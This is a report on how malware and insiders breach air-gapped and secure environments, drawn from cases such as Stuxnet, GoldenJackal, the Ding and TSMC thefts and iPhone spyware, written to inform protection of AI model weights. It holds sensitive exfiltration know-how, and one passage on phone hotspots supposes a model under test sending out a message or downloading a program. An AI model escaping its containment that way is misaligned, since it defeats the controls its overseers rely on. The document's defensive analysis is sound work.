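In 2019, Yahoo News published an account of how Stuxnet got into an Iranian nuclear facility. The Times of Israel's *Dutch mole planted infamous Stuxnet virus in Iran's nuclear program* reports that the account came from four intelligence sources, who said the Dutch intelligence agency AIVD had recruited an Iranian engineer at the request of the CIA and Israel's Mossad. The engineer posed as a mechanic working for a front company and brought the malware in on a USB drive, according to Dark Reading's *Iranian 'Mole' Carried Stuxnet to Iranian Nuclear Facility*.

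De Volkskrant later named a different person, the Dutch engineer Erik van Sabben. He worked for a heavy transport company in Dubai, did business in Iran and had an Iranian wife. SecurityWeek reports that the AIVD allegedly recruited him in 2005, and that one of the newspaper's sources said the malware was on a water pump he installed at Natanz. The Dutch technology magazine Computable summarises the finding by saying that the malware most probably got in on a pump, not a USB stick.

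The two accounts also differ on what the carrier knew. A mole with a front company and a USB drive presumably understood that the drive mattered. According to Cyber Daily, Van Sabben and the AIVD knew only that the operation would set back Iran's nuclear programme, not what kind of malware it used. Van Sabben died in a motorcycle accident in Dubai two years after the operation, so he can't be asked what he knew.

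Neither account is well established, because both depend on what intelligence sources told reporters years after the event, and such sources may want to protect an agent or a method. The pump story also leaves unclear how a pump could have infected a computer. Pumps are mechanical, so this one could have done so only if it came with setup software or with electronics that somebody connected to the plant's systems.

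The accounts may be partly compatible, since Stuxnet had several versions. Cyber Daily notes that van Sabben appears to have installed an earlier version than the one that spread to other computers. An early version from 2009 contained a Windows exploit that attackers had used in another worm in 2008. Whoever went into Natanz in 2007 could hardly have carried the 2009 version, so the attackers must have had another way to deliver it. An unwitting contractor's USB drive would have been enough, though that is a guess.

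The two accounts point to different defences. Locked USB ports and searches at the door could have stopped the engineer with the drive, but not a pump that the plant had ordered. AI data centres regularly receive power supplies, cooling equipment and replacement disks, and a guard looking for phones and drives has no reason to stop them.

### The Equation Group's conference discs

Some of the scientists from several countries who attended a 2009 conference in Houston later received a CD-ROM in the post. It contained conference material and a slideshow of photographs, but it also installed malware. Kaspersky's *Equation Group* (2015) attributes the disc to a hacking group that had been active since at least 2001 and was the most advanced the company had seen at the time.

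Kaspersky believes the attackers intercepted the discs on their way to the recipients and replaced them with altered copies. It does not know how they did it and does not think the organisers were involved. The scientists were expecting the discs and would have seen nothing wrong with them.

Kaspersky's *Equation Group: from Houston with love* describes how the disc worked. AutoRun started a program that tried three Windows flaws in turn to gain administrator rights, two of which were zero-days at the time. The program then displayed the photographs the recipient expected. If the computer had certain antivirus products, or if the date was after 1 July 2010, the program stopped there. Otherwise it installed DoubleFantasy, a small program that sent the attackers basic information about the computer so that they could decide whether the owner was worth spying on further.

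This was probably not an air-gap breach. DoubleFantasy reported over the internet and was set to delete itself if it could not reach its servers for 180 days, as would have happened on an isolated machine. The case is mainly useful as evidence that a capable attacker will tamper with media in the post. Kaspersky presumes that the group kept this method for important people it could not reach in other ways, such as through a website.

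The attackers built the disc's main program in December 2009, and Kaspersky published its findings in February 2015. Those findings do not establish how many recipients ran the disc or what the attackers learned from them. Kaspersky also found an installation disc for Oracle's database software that carried an older program from the same group. This second disc is closer to the problem an isolated site faces, because administrators have to bring installers in from outside and will run them with full rights.

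#### Fanny, a worm for mapping isolated networks

The same group had a worm, which Kaspersky named Fanny, that could cross air gaps. It used a hidden storage area on USB drives to carry out information about isolated computers and carry in the attackers' commands. Kaspersky concluded that Fanny's main purpose was to map air-gapped networks in the Middle East and Asia.

Kaspersky believes the attackers built Fanny in July 2008, and says its software first saw and blocked the worm that December. Fanny used two zero-days that later appeared in Stuxnet, including the malicious-shortcut flaw, so Kaspersky concluded that the Equation Group and Stuxnet's developers were either the same people or working closely together. Outside observers commonly believe the Equation Group is part of the NSA. Kaspersky's own clues are less direct. One code name it found, GROK, also appears in documents that Der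 Spiegel published.

Kaspersky took over the internet address that Fanny reported to and used it to map victims. Only computers with internet access can contact such an address directly, so the map alone does not show that any isolated network was infected. Judging only from Fanny's design, it is hard to believe that a state would build such a tool and never get it across an air gap.

Kaspersky also found modules that could rewrite the firmware of hard disks from more than a dozen brands, including Seagate, Western Digital and Samsung. The malware could survive reformatting the disk and reinstalling the operating system, and it could store data in a hidden area of the disk. Kaspersky identified only a few victims. These cases show that attackers have used altered disk firmware outside the laboratory, and that wiping a disk from an infected machine does not guarantee that it is safe to reuse.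 They are not evidence of supply-chain tampering, because the malware rewrote disks from computers it had already infected.

### GoldenJackal's attacks on an embassy and a government body

GoldenJackal is an espionage group that targets governments and diplomats in Europe, the Middle East and South Asia. ESET detected its tools at a South Asian country's embassy in Belarus in August and September 2019 and again in July 2021. The group repeatedly attacked a national government organisation in an EU country from May 2022 to March 2024.

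In May 2022, ESET found a set of tools that it could not link to any known group. The attackers later used a tool that resembled one Kaspersky had already described, which allowed ESET to connect them to GoldenJackal. ESET then traced the 2019 embassy attack in its older data, so the attack became public only in 2024.

#### The embassy in Belarus

ESET reconstructed the embassy attack as a round trip on a USB drive, beginning at an infected computer with internet access:

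1. Malware on the connected computer copied itself to the drive, probably hiding one of the user's folders and posing as that folder.
2. Someone took the drive to an isolated computer and opened what looked like the folder, which installed a program that ESET calls GoldenDealer.
3. GoldenDealer saved information about the isolated computer on the drive.
4. When the drive returned to the connected computer, GoldenDealer sent the information to the attackers and received new programs for the isolated machine.
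5. On the next trip, GoldenDealer ran those programs without anyone having to click.

Another tool, GoldenRobo, ran on the connected computer and collected files from every drive it could find, including USB drives. It looked for documents, pictures and archives from the past seven days, and for digital certificates, encryption keys and settings for private network connections.

ESET deduced parts of this account. It never saw the component used in the first step and inferred its behaviour from a similar tool that the group used later. It also never saw the component that must have copied files from the isolated computer onto the drive, and it could not find out how the attackers first got into the embassy. ESET is confident that the group targeted the embassy's air-gapped systems, and the reconstruction is convincing, but nobody has published a list of what was taken or shown that a particular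 secret left an isolated machine.

The carrier was presumably an embassy employee who moved files between two computers without knowing about the breach, since a knowing carrier would not have needed a fake folder.

#### The government body in the EU

For the second target, the group built a new set of tools and divided the work among several computers in the victim's network. Some computers collected files, others passed them along, and others sent them out through ordinary services such as Google Drive and Outlook email. One tool discarded emails from a long list of uninteresting senders, many of them newsletters and press offices. ESET took the list's length as a sign that the attackers had been active for some time.

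The evidence that the attackers crossed an air gap is weaker here. ESET describes the tools as capable of targeting air-gapped systems. GoldenAce, which spread malware and collected files through USB drives, could target such systems but was not built specifically for that purpose. ESET documents a long theft from a government network, with tools that would also have worked across an air gap if one of the employees' drives had crossed it.

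One of the collection tools copied documents and scripts from USB drives if the files were no larger than 20 megabytes and had changed in the past two weeks. Those limits did not apply to files with a word such as "pass", "login" or "key" in their names. A tool with those settings would miss a file of model weights but would copy a recent research note, a training script or the key to an encrypted disk.

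ESET does not attribute GoldenJackal to any country. Its only clue is a phrase in the code that Turla and one other group also use. The phrase may mean that the developers speak Russian, but ESET treats it as low-confidence evidence.

### Campaigns disclosed in 2025 and 2026

Two newer campaigns have revived interest in USB malware, but neither is as well documented as the embassy case.

In August 2025, IBM researchers discovered SnakeDisk, a USB worm they attribute to the China-aligned group Mustang Panda. ThaiCERT's *Mustang Panda Deploys SnakeDisk Malware to Target Thai IPs* (2025) explains that the worm moves a drive's files into hidden subfolders and leaves a decoy in their place. It then installs Yokai, a backdoor that lets the attackers control the computer remotely. The Hacker News (2025) describes Mustang Panda as state-sponsored and active since at least 2012.

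SnakeDisk is a doubtful example of an air-gap breach. Mühr and Chung (2025), in *Hive0154, aka Mustang Panda, drops updated Toneshell backdoor*, report that the worm runs only on devices with internet addresses in Thailand. An isolated computer normally has no public internet address, so the worm should not run on it. It seems more likely that the restriction is meant to keep the worm inside one country, perhaps so that fewer foreign researchers find it. Remote control also requires a connection. An attacker could presumably remove the address check, but the version IBM describes seems to be for ordinary connected computers.

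The campaign by the North Korean group APT37 is a more serious candidate, because it includes THUMBSBD, a program built to bridge air gaps. THUMBSBD passes commands through hidden folders on USB drives, as Paganini describes. Another tool installs the programming language Ruby, disguised as a USB utility, and the malware runs through it. Infosecurity Magazine's *North Korea's APT37 Expands Toolkit to Breach Air-Gapped Networks* lists six tools in the campaign, five of them previously unknown, so the group has invested in this recently.

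Park's reference to infecting air-gapped systems could describe an actual infection or what the code does when it runs. Because no isolated machine has been identified, it is safer to read it as a capability. Infosecurity Magazine lists electronics, aerospace and car manufacturing among APT37's target industries, so the group's interests extend beyond governments.

The clearest recent case of an infected drive used on isolated systems was at the Japanese army's headquarters in Itami, and it does not seem to have involved a sophisticated attacker.

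### What the cases share, and what the record leaves out

Apart from Natanz, these attacks depended on people who did not know they were helping. The attackers designed their malware around work that people were already doing. Soldiers moved files between networks, scientists looked at photographs from a conference, and embassy staff opened what seemed to be their own folders. Background checks would have made little difference, since most of the carriers were loyal. Scanning at a transfer station could have caught Agent.BTZ once its signature was known, but would have been less likely to catch custom tools like GoldenJackal's.

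Investigators were also rarely able to find out how an infection started. The Pentagon never found the drive that started its infection, Kaspersky does not know who intercepted the discs or where, and ESET never learned how GoldenJackal got into either of its targets. Better records would have made these questions easier to answer, though they would not have kept the malware out. A site that numbers every drive and logs each use can at least establish which machines an infected drive was plugged into.

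Most of the discoveries came from activity outside the isolated network, or from attempts to contact the outside. Agent.BTZ was detected because it sent signals, researchers found Stuxnet on computers elsewhere, and reports from ESET's own software led the company to GoldenJackal. So worms that spread widely are probably overrepresented in the public record compared with operations in which an attacker sent one person in once.

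Victims also decide what to publish. The US government kept the 2008 breach classified until Lynn wrote about it two years later, adding that it was not the only successful intrusion into American military networks. ESET has not named the embassy's country or the European government body. A private company that lost research secrets would have commercial reasons to keep quiet. The true number of breaches is certainly higher than the published number, but the published cases give no basis for estimating by how much.

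None of the isolated networks in these cases belonged to an AI laboratory. This is weak evidence that such laboratories are safe, because fully air-gapped frontier research is still mostly a plan and attackers have had few such networks to breach. The victims who most resemble AI researchers are the scientists from the Houston conference, who were not careless by the standards of their profession. Researchers accept slides and datasets from colleagues every week, and an isolated laboratory would have to get them to treat those files as suspect.

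## How do insiders carry data out on their own devices?

An insider can take data out of a protected system without malware, because they already have an account, a badge and a reason to open the files. They only have to copy or photograph the files and leave the building. Some insiders take data out with no bad intent and then lose it. In all these cases the insider knows they are carrying data, unlike the owner of a phone that an outsider has secretly taken over.

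### Manning and Snowden

Chelsea Manning was a US Army intelligence analyst in 2009 and 2010, working in a Sensitive Compartmented Information Facility (SCIF) at a base near Baghdad. A SCIF is a room that the government accredits for its most sensitive intelligence. Her computer was on SIPRNet, one of the classified networks that Agent.BTZ had infected a year earlier.

Manning told her court-martial in February 2013 that she had copied military reports from Iraq and Afghanistan onto a rewritable CD, taken the disc to her living quarters and loaded the files onto her own laptop. She then put them on a memory card, carried it to the United States on leave, and sent the files to WikiLeaks over the internet. She said she had first copied the reports as a backup in case the network went down. In online chats in 2010, she had also described bringing in discs of music and writing files over the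 songs.

Chelsea Manning gave WikiLeaks more than 700,000 documents. A military judge sentenced her to 35 years in prison, and President Obama commuted most of the sentence in 2017.

The Pentagon's ban on flash media was still in force when Manning copied the war reports in January 2010, but it didn't cover CDs, and her workstation could write them. The Pentagon needed to block writing to discs as well, and it later did. Officials told a Senate committee in March 2011 that they had turned off writing to removable media on all but about 12% of SIPRNet computers. An alarm on unusually large downloads would also have helped, since few junior analysts need hundreds of thousands of reports at once.

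Edward Snowden worked for NSA contractors in Hawaii, partly as a systems administrator. The House intelligence committee's 2016 review concluded that he began downloading files in bulk in the summer of 2012 and took copies of an estimated 1.5 million documents. He gave journalists far fewer. Prosecutors charged him in 2013, but he has lived in Russia since, and no court has tested the government's account.

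US officials told the *Los Angeles Times* in June 2013 that Snowden had used a thumb drive. The NSA already banned such drives, but a former official told the newspaper that there were always exceptions, particularly for network administrators. In his memoir, Snowden wrote that he used small memory cards, which took hours to fill. Either way, he could attach storage to a machine that held secrets without anyone else present. In June 2013, the NSA's director told Congress that the agency would introduce a two-person rule for administrators.

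Leaks like Manning's are easier to prevent, because most analysts can do their jobs without a disc writer. Administrators are harder to restrict because their work includes moving files and attaching storage. An AI developer has the same difficulty with the staff who run its training cluster. These staff have the widest access to the weights and the best reasons to ask for an exemption from the rules on drives.

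### Ding's theft from Google went over a network

The best-documented case of an insider stealing AI secrets is that of Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer. A federal jury in San Francisco convicted him in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven counts of theft of trade secrets, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*.

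The files Ding took covered Google's custom AI chips, its networking hardware, and the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer (Business Today, *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup*, 2026). They did not include model weights. During the same period, Ding founded a company in China that proposed to train large models.

Prosecutors told the jury that Ding copied the contents of internal documents into Apple's Notes app and turned the notes into PDFs, as Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent* reports. He uploaded more than 2,000 pages to his personal Google Cloud account starting in May 2022, according to Help Net Security's *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets*. He downloaded the material to his own computer only in December 2023, shortly before he resigned.

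The data left Google over the internet, and the personal computer was involved only afterward. An air gap would have blocked the upload.

In August 2026 the trial judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out Ding's convictions on the seven espionage counts because prosecutors had not shown that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. He upheld the trade-secret counts, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that he described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble".

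On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one year minus one day in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. Ding must also pay a fine and nearly $190,000 in restitution. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) reports the fine as $2,500, while Business Today reports it as $25,000. He is appealing, and the State Department has sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

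At Google, a disorganised employee uploaded documents for about a year, and they were still in his account when he prepared to leave. A better-organised employee would probably have done at least as well, so the judge's low opinion of the theft is not reassuring for Google.

### Photographing the screen

Photographing a screen bypasses every control on ports, drives and networks, because the file never leaves the computer. The clearest case involved TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, and went through the courts in Taiwan.

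Chen Li-ming was a TSMC engineer who left for the Taiwanese subsidiary of Tokyo Electron, a Japanese firm that sells chip-making equipment to TSMC. Domino Theory's *Former TSMC engineer gets 10 years for chip secrets theft* summarises the facts the court released. In August 2023, Chen met a former colleague in an external meeting room at TSMC's headquarters. The colleague opened a file about TSMC's 2-nanometre process on his work laptop and let Chen photograph it with his phone. In May 2025, Chen did much the same at the home of another employee, who had opened a file through remote access. A third employee borrowed a colleague's password to get into the company's database and sent Chen pictures of files about an even more advanced process.

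The court sentenced Chen to ten years in prison and the three employees to between two and six years. It found that Chen had photographed, copied and passed on the material to help Tokyo Electron improve its bids, according to WOKV's *Taiwan court sentences ex-Tokyo Electron staff to 10 years*. The judge thought Chen mainly wanted to do better at his own job. Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC employees receive final sentences in trade secret leak case* reports that the Supreme Court rejected the TSMC engineers' last appeals on 30 July 2026, so these findings are now final.

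The most quoted figure in the case, that Chen took over 700 photographs, is less certain. TechNode's *Three TSMC employees arrested for 2nm tech leak* (2025) reported it in the first days after the arrests, citing a Chinese news site. Domino Theory's account of the ruling gives no total.

The pictures soon went onto networks. Investigators found TSMC secrets in Tokyo Electron Taiwan's cloud storage, according to Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC engineer gets 10-year sentence in tech leak case* (2026). An employee of the subsidiary received a suspended sentence for deleting photos Chen had taken, TVBS News reports, and she has appealed. Tokyo Electron says neither the court nor its own inquiry found that the company was involved as an organisation.

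An isolated environment with fixed workstations would have prevented two of these thefts the way they were carried out, because nobody could have opened the files at home or carried them to a meeting room on a laptop. It would not have stopped an employee from photographing a workstation, which requires an enforced ban on phones to prevent.

TSMC found irregularities during an internal investigation and reported them to the authorities in July 2025, almost two years after the meeting at its headquarters. Access logs can record that an employee opened a file, but not whether someone photographed the screen with a phone, so the company had to infer the theft from unusual access patterns.

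#### When monitoring pushes a thief towards a camera

A U.S. indictment from February 2026 alleges that three people began photographing material after a company caught them copying files. Two are sisters who worked at Google, and the third is the husband of one of them and worked at another technology company. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Silicon Valley Engineers Charged With Stealing Trade Secrets From Leading Tech Companies* describes the charges, which concern processor security and cryptography, not AI. The defendants are presumed innocent.

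According to the indictment, the sisters sent Google files over the network to channels on an outside messaging platform, and the group later copied them to personal devices. Google's security systems detected one sister's activity, and the company cut off her access in August 2023. She then signed a statement that she had shared nothing outside the company. Prosecutors allege that over the following months, she and her husband photographed hundreds of screens showing confidential material from both companies. The night before the couple flew to Iran in December 2023, she allegedly took about 24 photographs of his work computer with her phone.

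If the charges are right, Google's monitoring worked against bulk copying but had no effect on the photographs. It was still worth having, because a few hundred photographs hold much less than a few hundred files and are slow to take. But a determined insider who couldn't upload documents because of an air gap would probably also look for another way to take them, and most people carry a phone with a camera.

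### The recording device at OpenAI

The case closest to frontier AI research became public in October 2026, when the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer. The company had found a recording device hidden in a conference room where people discussed its research, product plans and business opportunities, according to *Saudi national accused of planting recording device in OpenAI executive conference room* (Compton and Casiano, 2026). The National's *OpenAI says Saudi citizen arrested over hidden recording device in office* (2026) reports that the device was plugged into a USB port on the back of a television and covered with toilet paper.

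Prosecutors have since alleged that the engineer also uploaded files to Dropbox, a cloud storage service, and photographed confidential files, according to Moon's (2026) *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*. They also allege that he was in contact with the Saudi royal family and was preparing to leave the country, according to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*. A court ordered him to stay in custody after prosecutors argued that he had "considerable resources and ties to Saudi Arabia", Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Must Stay In Custody In Recording Case* reports. The order concerned flight risk and was not a finding of guilt.

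The charges as described cover three ways of taking information. An air gap would have blocked only the Dropbox uploads. Locking the computers' USB ports would not have stopped a recorder on a television, and sites tend not to secure televisions as they do computers. The recorder would also have picked up whatever people said aloud, including any discussion of why a training method works, which could be worth more to a rival than the code.

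This is the only one of these cases in which an AI developer found a planted device. It happened in an ordinary office, so it isn't direct evidence about isolated environments, where guards might have stopped the recorder at the door.

Other insiders have copied files to their own equipment. Chenguang Gong, an engineer, pleaded guilty to stealing trade secrets from a research firm near Los Angeles, and a judge sentenced him to 46 months in prison. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, he transferred more than 3,600 files, some of them about technology for detecting missile launches. When prosecutors charged him, they said the files went to personal storage devices. In a 2025 lawsuit against OpenAI, the AI developer xAI alleged that a departing engineer had sent source code to his personal devices with AirDrop, Apple's short-range wireless file transfer. If that is true, the code could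 have left without passing through the internet, and an isolated site that left its laptops' radios on would be vulnerable to the same method.

### Drives and laptops that people lose

In May 2006 a burglar stole a laptop and an external hard drive from the Maryland home of a data analyst at the US Department of Veterans Affairs. The analyst had taken work home, and the stolen equipment held the unencrypted names, birth dates and Social Security numbers of about 26.5 million people. The department's inspector general found that senior officials were slow to grasp the scale of the loss, and the department did not tell the public until nearly three weeks after the burglary.

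The burglar apparently did not know what was on the drive. The police recovered the equipment in June, and the FBI concluded from a forensic examination that nobody had opened the files. The department still paid $20 million in 2009 to settle lawsuits. If the analyst's copy had been encrypted, the department would only have had to replace some hardware.

In October 2017 a member of the public found a Heathrow Airport employee's USB drive in a London street, looked at it on a library computer and passed it to a newspaper. The drive held more than 1,000 files, without encryption or a password. The newspaper reported that the files included security arrangements for the Queen's journeys through the airport.

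The Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data-protection regulator, fined Heathrow's airport company £120,000 in 2018. Its investigation covered only the personal data, a small part of the files. It found that just 2% of the company's 6,500 staff had received training in data protection, and that staff widely used removable media against company policy. Apparently nothing on the company's computers stopped people from copying files to an unencrypted drive.

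Both losses began with someone moving data for convenience. AI researchers are similarly tempted, and according to Thiergart, some still kept weights on their own laptops in 2025. An isolated environment might make this more common, because people who can't reach their files from home have more reason to carry a copy. Software that refuses to write to unencrypted drives protects well against accidental loss, since employees don't have to remember to encrypt the data. It does little against a deliberate thief, who may have the drive's password.

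### Seventeen minutes for the weights, one photograph for the insight

An insider who can read a one-terabyte weights file and connect a portable drive to the machine could copy the file in about 17 minutes at one gigabyte a second. The drive would fit in a pocket. In 2010, Manning used rewritable CDs, which hold about 700 megabytes each, so she would have needed more than 1,400 of them for a file this size.

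Cameras have improved too, but they are still no use for copying weights. Suppose a screen shows 5,000 characters and an insider displays the weights as hexadecimal text, which uses two characters per byte. Each photograph captures 2,500 bytes, so copying the whole file takes 400 million photographs. The table compares the two methods, assuming one photograph every ten seconds and, for the documents, one page per photograph.

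| What the insider takes | Copying to a drive | Photographing a screen |
|---|---|---|
| Weights file, one terabyte | about 17 minutes | about 127 years |
| 2,000 pages of documents, as in Ding's case | about a second or less | about five and a half hours |
| Insight, ten lines of code | effectively instant | one photograph |

The figures for Ding's documents suggest that he did not need the cloud account to take them. An employee with a phone could have photographed the same pages in the time of a few lunch breaks, spread over a month, with no upload for anyone to detect.

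A limit on copying protects weights because they are much larger than anything else staff need to take out. If a site lets each person export one gigabyte a day, which is generous for charts, logs and papers, one person would need 1,000 days to take out a terabyte of weights. Several insiders working together could do it faster, as could a thief who shrank the file by storing each weight less precisely, but the site would still have months to notice. The site can also set an alarm at a level that legitimate work would rarely reach. A limit on network bandwidth works for the same reason.

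A daily export limit can't stop someone from taking out an insight. Ten lines of code take up less than a millionth of the allowance. To block them, the site would have to set the limit below the length of a short email, and then nobody could export any results. Reviewers could read everything that goes out, but they would have to recognise the important ten lines among thousands of ordinary ones. The limit also doesn't apply to photographs.

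Even a small amount of stolen data can cause a large loss. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that from 2012 to 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power language models needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. A rival who obtained eight months of those improvements could in principle train an equally good model with half the computing power. The researchers add that stolen weights can reveal some of the techniques behind them, so protecting the weights also protects a few of the insights.

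Theft is easiest when one photograph is enough, though. Chen went back to TSMC's employees repeatedly between 2023 and 2025, and Ding collected thousands of pages, presumably because neither could get what he wanted from a single page. A large training run depends in large part on many small engineering choices. A site has a better chance against someone who needs hundreds of pages, because it can limit how many documents each person opens and investigate unusual reading.

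To protect a short, valuable idea, a site has to limit who sees it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call this compartmentalisation and make it the central principle of their framework. It means researchers learn less from one another, which may slow the work that the secrecy is meant to protect. Compartmentalisation also depends on people not sharing accounts. The TSMC employee who borrowed a password was reading files under a colleague's name, so the access log would have pointed investigators to the wrong person.

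## What can a phone or smartwatch do inside a secure room?

A phone or watch can contribute to a breach without its owner knowing. Spies have installed software on phones to record through the microphone, and one such campaign targeted dozens of employees at a security company. Someone who wants a missing file can also use a phone to connect an isolated computer to the internet, though few such cases are public. Researchers have shown that a phone or watch can receive data that malware hides in sound, radio emissions or light, but the well-documented examples all come from laboratories.

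### Phones that listen, watch and track

A zero-click attack runs an attacker's code on a phone without the owner clicking a link or making any other mistake. Phones process many incoming messages before anyone reads them, for example to prepare a preview of an attachment. If the software that does this has a flaw, an attacker who knows the owner's number or account can exploit it by sending a message. Staff training usually warns people about suspicious links, but neither training nor care prevents this attack, because it doesn't depend on anything the owner decides.

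Operation Triangulation, an espionage campaign against iPhones, worked this way. Kaspersky discovered it in early 2023, when it noticed suspicious network activity from its employees' devices. Investigators collected iPhones and iPads from around the office to inspect. In June, Kaspersky (2023) announced that the attackers had targeted dozens of its staff. According to ITPro's *Kaspersky traces spyware attack on staff iOS devices back to 2019*, the company believed the attackers were after senior employees. If the traces from 2019 mark the start of the campaign, Kaspersky, whose business is detecting malware, didn't notice it for about four years.

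Kaspersky did not say who was responsible. On the day of the announcement, Russia's security service, the FSB, accused American intelligence of hacking iPhones with Apple's help. Apple denied it.

#### How Operation Triangulation worked

The attack used four zero-days and worked on iPhones running iOS 16.2 or earlier. Kaspersky called it the most sophisticated attack chain it had ever seen. It began with an iMessage attachment that the owner could not see. The attachment made the phone silently open a web page, which checked whether the phone might belong to a security researcher. A second program ran more checks and deleted crash reports and traces of the message. If the attackers were satisfied, their server sent the main spying program, TriangleDB.

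TriangleDB existed only in the phone's memory, so restarting the phone removed it, according to Kaspersky's *TriangleDB*. The attackers then had to reinfect the phone, which they could do by sending another message.

Once TriangleDB was running, the attackers could add modules to it. Kaspersky describes one that recorded through the microphone for three hours by default. It ran only if the battery was more than 10% charged. The attackers could also set it to stop when the screen came on, presumably so that the owner wouldn't see the coloured dot iPhones show while the microphone is in use. Other modules copied stored passwords, messages from WhatsApp and Telegram, and text the phone had recognised in the owner's photographs.

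Kaspersky's findings show what the microphone module could do, but not which conversations it captured. A three-hour research meeting, at 150 words a minute, comes to 27,000 words and could easily include several algorithmic insights, along with the reasons why they work. Compressed to 10 kilobits a second, a reasonable rate for speech, the recording would take up about 13.5 megabytes, which a phone can upload in seconds.

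#### A recording can wait for a signal

Thick walls or a basement may cut a phone off from the mobile network, but the phone can still record. The Triangulation module saved its recordings as encrypted files, and TriangleDB uploaded them separately. An attacker using a similar tool would have to start the recording before the phone lost its signal, and could collect the file after the owner left the building.

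An isolated site would also struggle to detect such an infection the way Kaspersky did, by monitoring the office Wi-Fi that its employees' phones had joined. At a site with no Wi-Fi, phones would use the mobile network, and the employer would see none of their traffic.

Cameras are less useful to an outside attacker than microphones, because a camera can't record anything useful from inside a pocket. If the owner props the phone up on a desk or holds it in front of a screen, the attacker can get the same pictures as an employee who photographs the screen on purpose. Kaspersky's account of the Triangulation modules mentions none that operated the camera, but other spyware can. Citizen Lab's *Something to Remember Us By* examined a phone that the Russian authorities had confiscated and returned. The phone contained a doctored version of a legitimate app that requested permission to record video,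 capture the screen and track the phone's location. In December 2025, Reporters Without Borders described an Android spying app, ResidentBat, that declared its use of the microphone, camera and location, and could read the text in other apps.

The confiscated phone shows that an attacker who has a device for a few hours may not need a zero-click exploit. AI researchers travel to conferences abroad, where a border officer or hotel thief could get that kind of access.

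Location tracking affects even people who leave their phones in a locker at the door. The Triangulation module could estimate a phone's position from nearby mobile masts when GPS was unavailable, as it often is indoors. Over a few weeks, this tracking would reveal which employees work at an isolated site, when they arrive, and where the site is if the developer has kept its address secret. An attacker could use this information to choose whom to bribe, or whose home computer to infect in the hope that the employee will carry a USB drive from it into the site.

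#### The tools have spread to criminals

Four zero-days are expensive, so in 2023 it was probably fair to assume that only the strongest states would attack a developer's staff like this. But in March 2026, Google and the security company iVerify described Coruna, a package of ready-made iPhone attacks. According to Kaspersky's *Coruna*, a surveillance vendor's customer used it first, other attackers then used it through websites in Ukraine, and it later appeared in financially motivated attacks in China.

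Coruna contains five exploits for the iPhone's kernel, the core of its operating system. One is an updated version of an exploit from Operation Triangulation. Kaspersky (2026) is confident that the same author wrote the kernel exploits in both.

Coruna is easier to defend against than the original. It infects a phone only if the owner visits a web page that carries it, and it relies on flaws that Apple has already fixed, so prompt updates would protect most people. An employer can require updates on phones it manages, but can only ask employees to update their personal phones.

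### Accidental links to the internet

Phones have several built-in ways to share an internet connection. An employee can use any of them on an isolated computer, which breaks the air gap without malware.

The most familiar way for a phone to connect an isolated computer to the internet is a hotspot, a small Wi-Fi network that the phone creates. The computer needs a Wi-Fi radio to join it. Isolated computers should not have one, but laptops and many desktop motherboards come with one built in. Switching the radio off in the settings is less secure than removing it, because anyone with administrator rights can switch it back on. A computer that has joined a hotspot once may also rejoin it automatically, so a two-minute exception can recur whenever the phone is nearby with its hotspot on.

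Ordinary phones can share their internet connection with a computer over a USB cable, even if the computer has no radio. This is a menu setting called tethering, and plugging in a phone to charge does not normally start it. On some phones, though, a hotspot that the owner has left on also works over the cable, so someone who only wanted to charge the phone could connect the computer to the internet by accident.

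Bluetooth is slower than Wi-Fi and has a shorter range. A computer paired with a phone can exchange files with it, and on many systems can use the phone's internet connection. Earbuds carry only sound, so pairing them with a workstation does not open a route to the internet. But Bluetooth has to stay on for them to work, and the workstation could then be paired with a phone. Some watches have their own mobile connection but generally cannot share it with a computer, so they are a smaller risk here than phones.

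A phone's connection is fast enough to send model weights out of a secure room. At 50 megabits a second, a good mobile upload speed, a one-terabyte file would take about 44 hours. Malware already on the isolated network could contact its operator within seconds. Agent.BTZ kept trying to do that on classified American networks, so a worm like it would use the first hotspot that anyone turned on. A model under test could also send a message or download a small program in a few seconds.

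Phones can do this, but how often it happens on isolated networks is unknown, and no public case seems to involve an AI developer. An incident with a similar motive, though it involved computers rather than phones, occurred at a nuclear plant in Ukraine. In July 2019, the country's security service searched the South Ukraine power plant and found cryptocurrency-mining equipment in its offices. Staff had reportedly connected part of the internal network to the internet to run the equipment, and they did it to make money rather than to spy. Sites that discover an employee's hotspot presumably tend to treat it as a disciplinary matter, so the shortage of published cases is only weak evidence that such links are rare.

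Accidental links are easier to detect than recordings. Each isolated computer can run a small program that regularly tries to reach an outside address and raises an alarm if it succeeds.

### Hidden signals from an infected computer

To use a covert channel, malware makes the isolated computer do something that a nearby device can sense, such as play a sound too high for people to hear. A phone or watch then turns the signal back into data.

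All the phone and watch demonstrations described here require malware already on the isolated computer to find the secret and produce the signal. A phone in the room cannot make a clean computer transmit its files. Specialists can pick up some stray emissions from clean computers, which is one reason governments shield rooms.

The attacker therefore has to get malware onto the computer first, most likely on a USB drive. The attacker also needs an accomplice with a receiver or, more ambitiously, malware on the phone or watch of someone who works there. The computer and the receiving device then have to be close together for long enough to transfer the data. This is much harder than carrying stolen files out on the drive that brought the malware in, so it makes sense mainly at a site that prevents files from leaving that way, for example by accepting only write-once discs.

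#### Sound to a smartwatch

Mordechai Guri of Ben-Gurion University in Israel has published many of the best-known demonstrations. In *SmartAttack* (Guri, 2025), he used a computer's speakers to send data in near-inaudible sound to an app on a smartwatch. He reports distances of more than 6 metres and rates of up to 50 bits per second.

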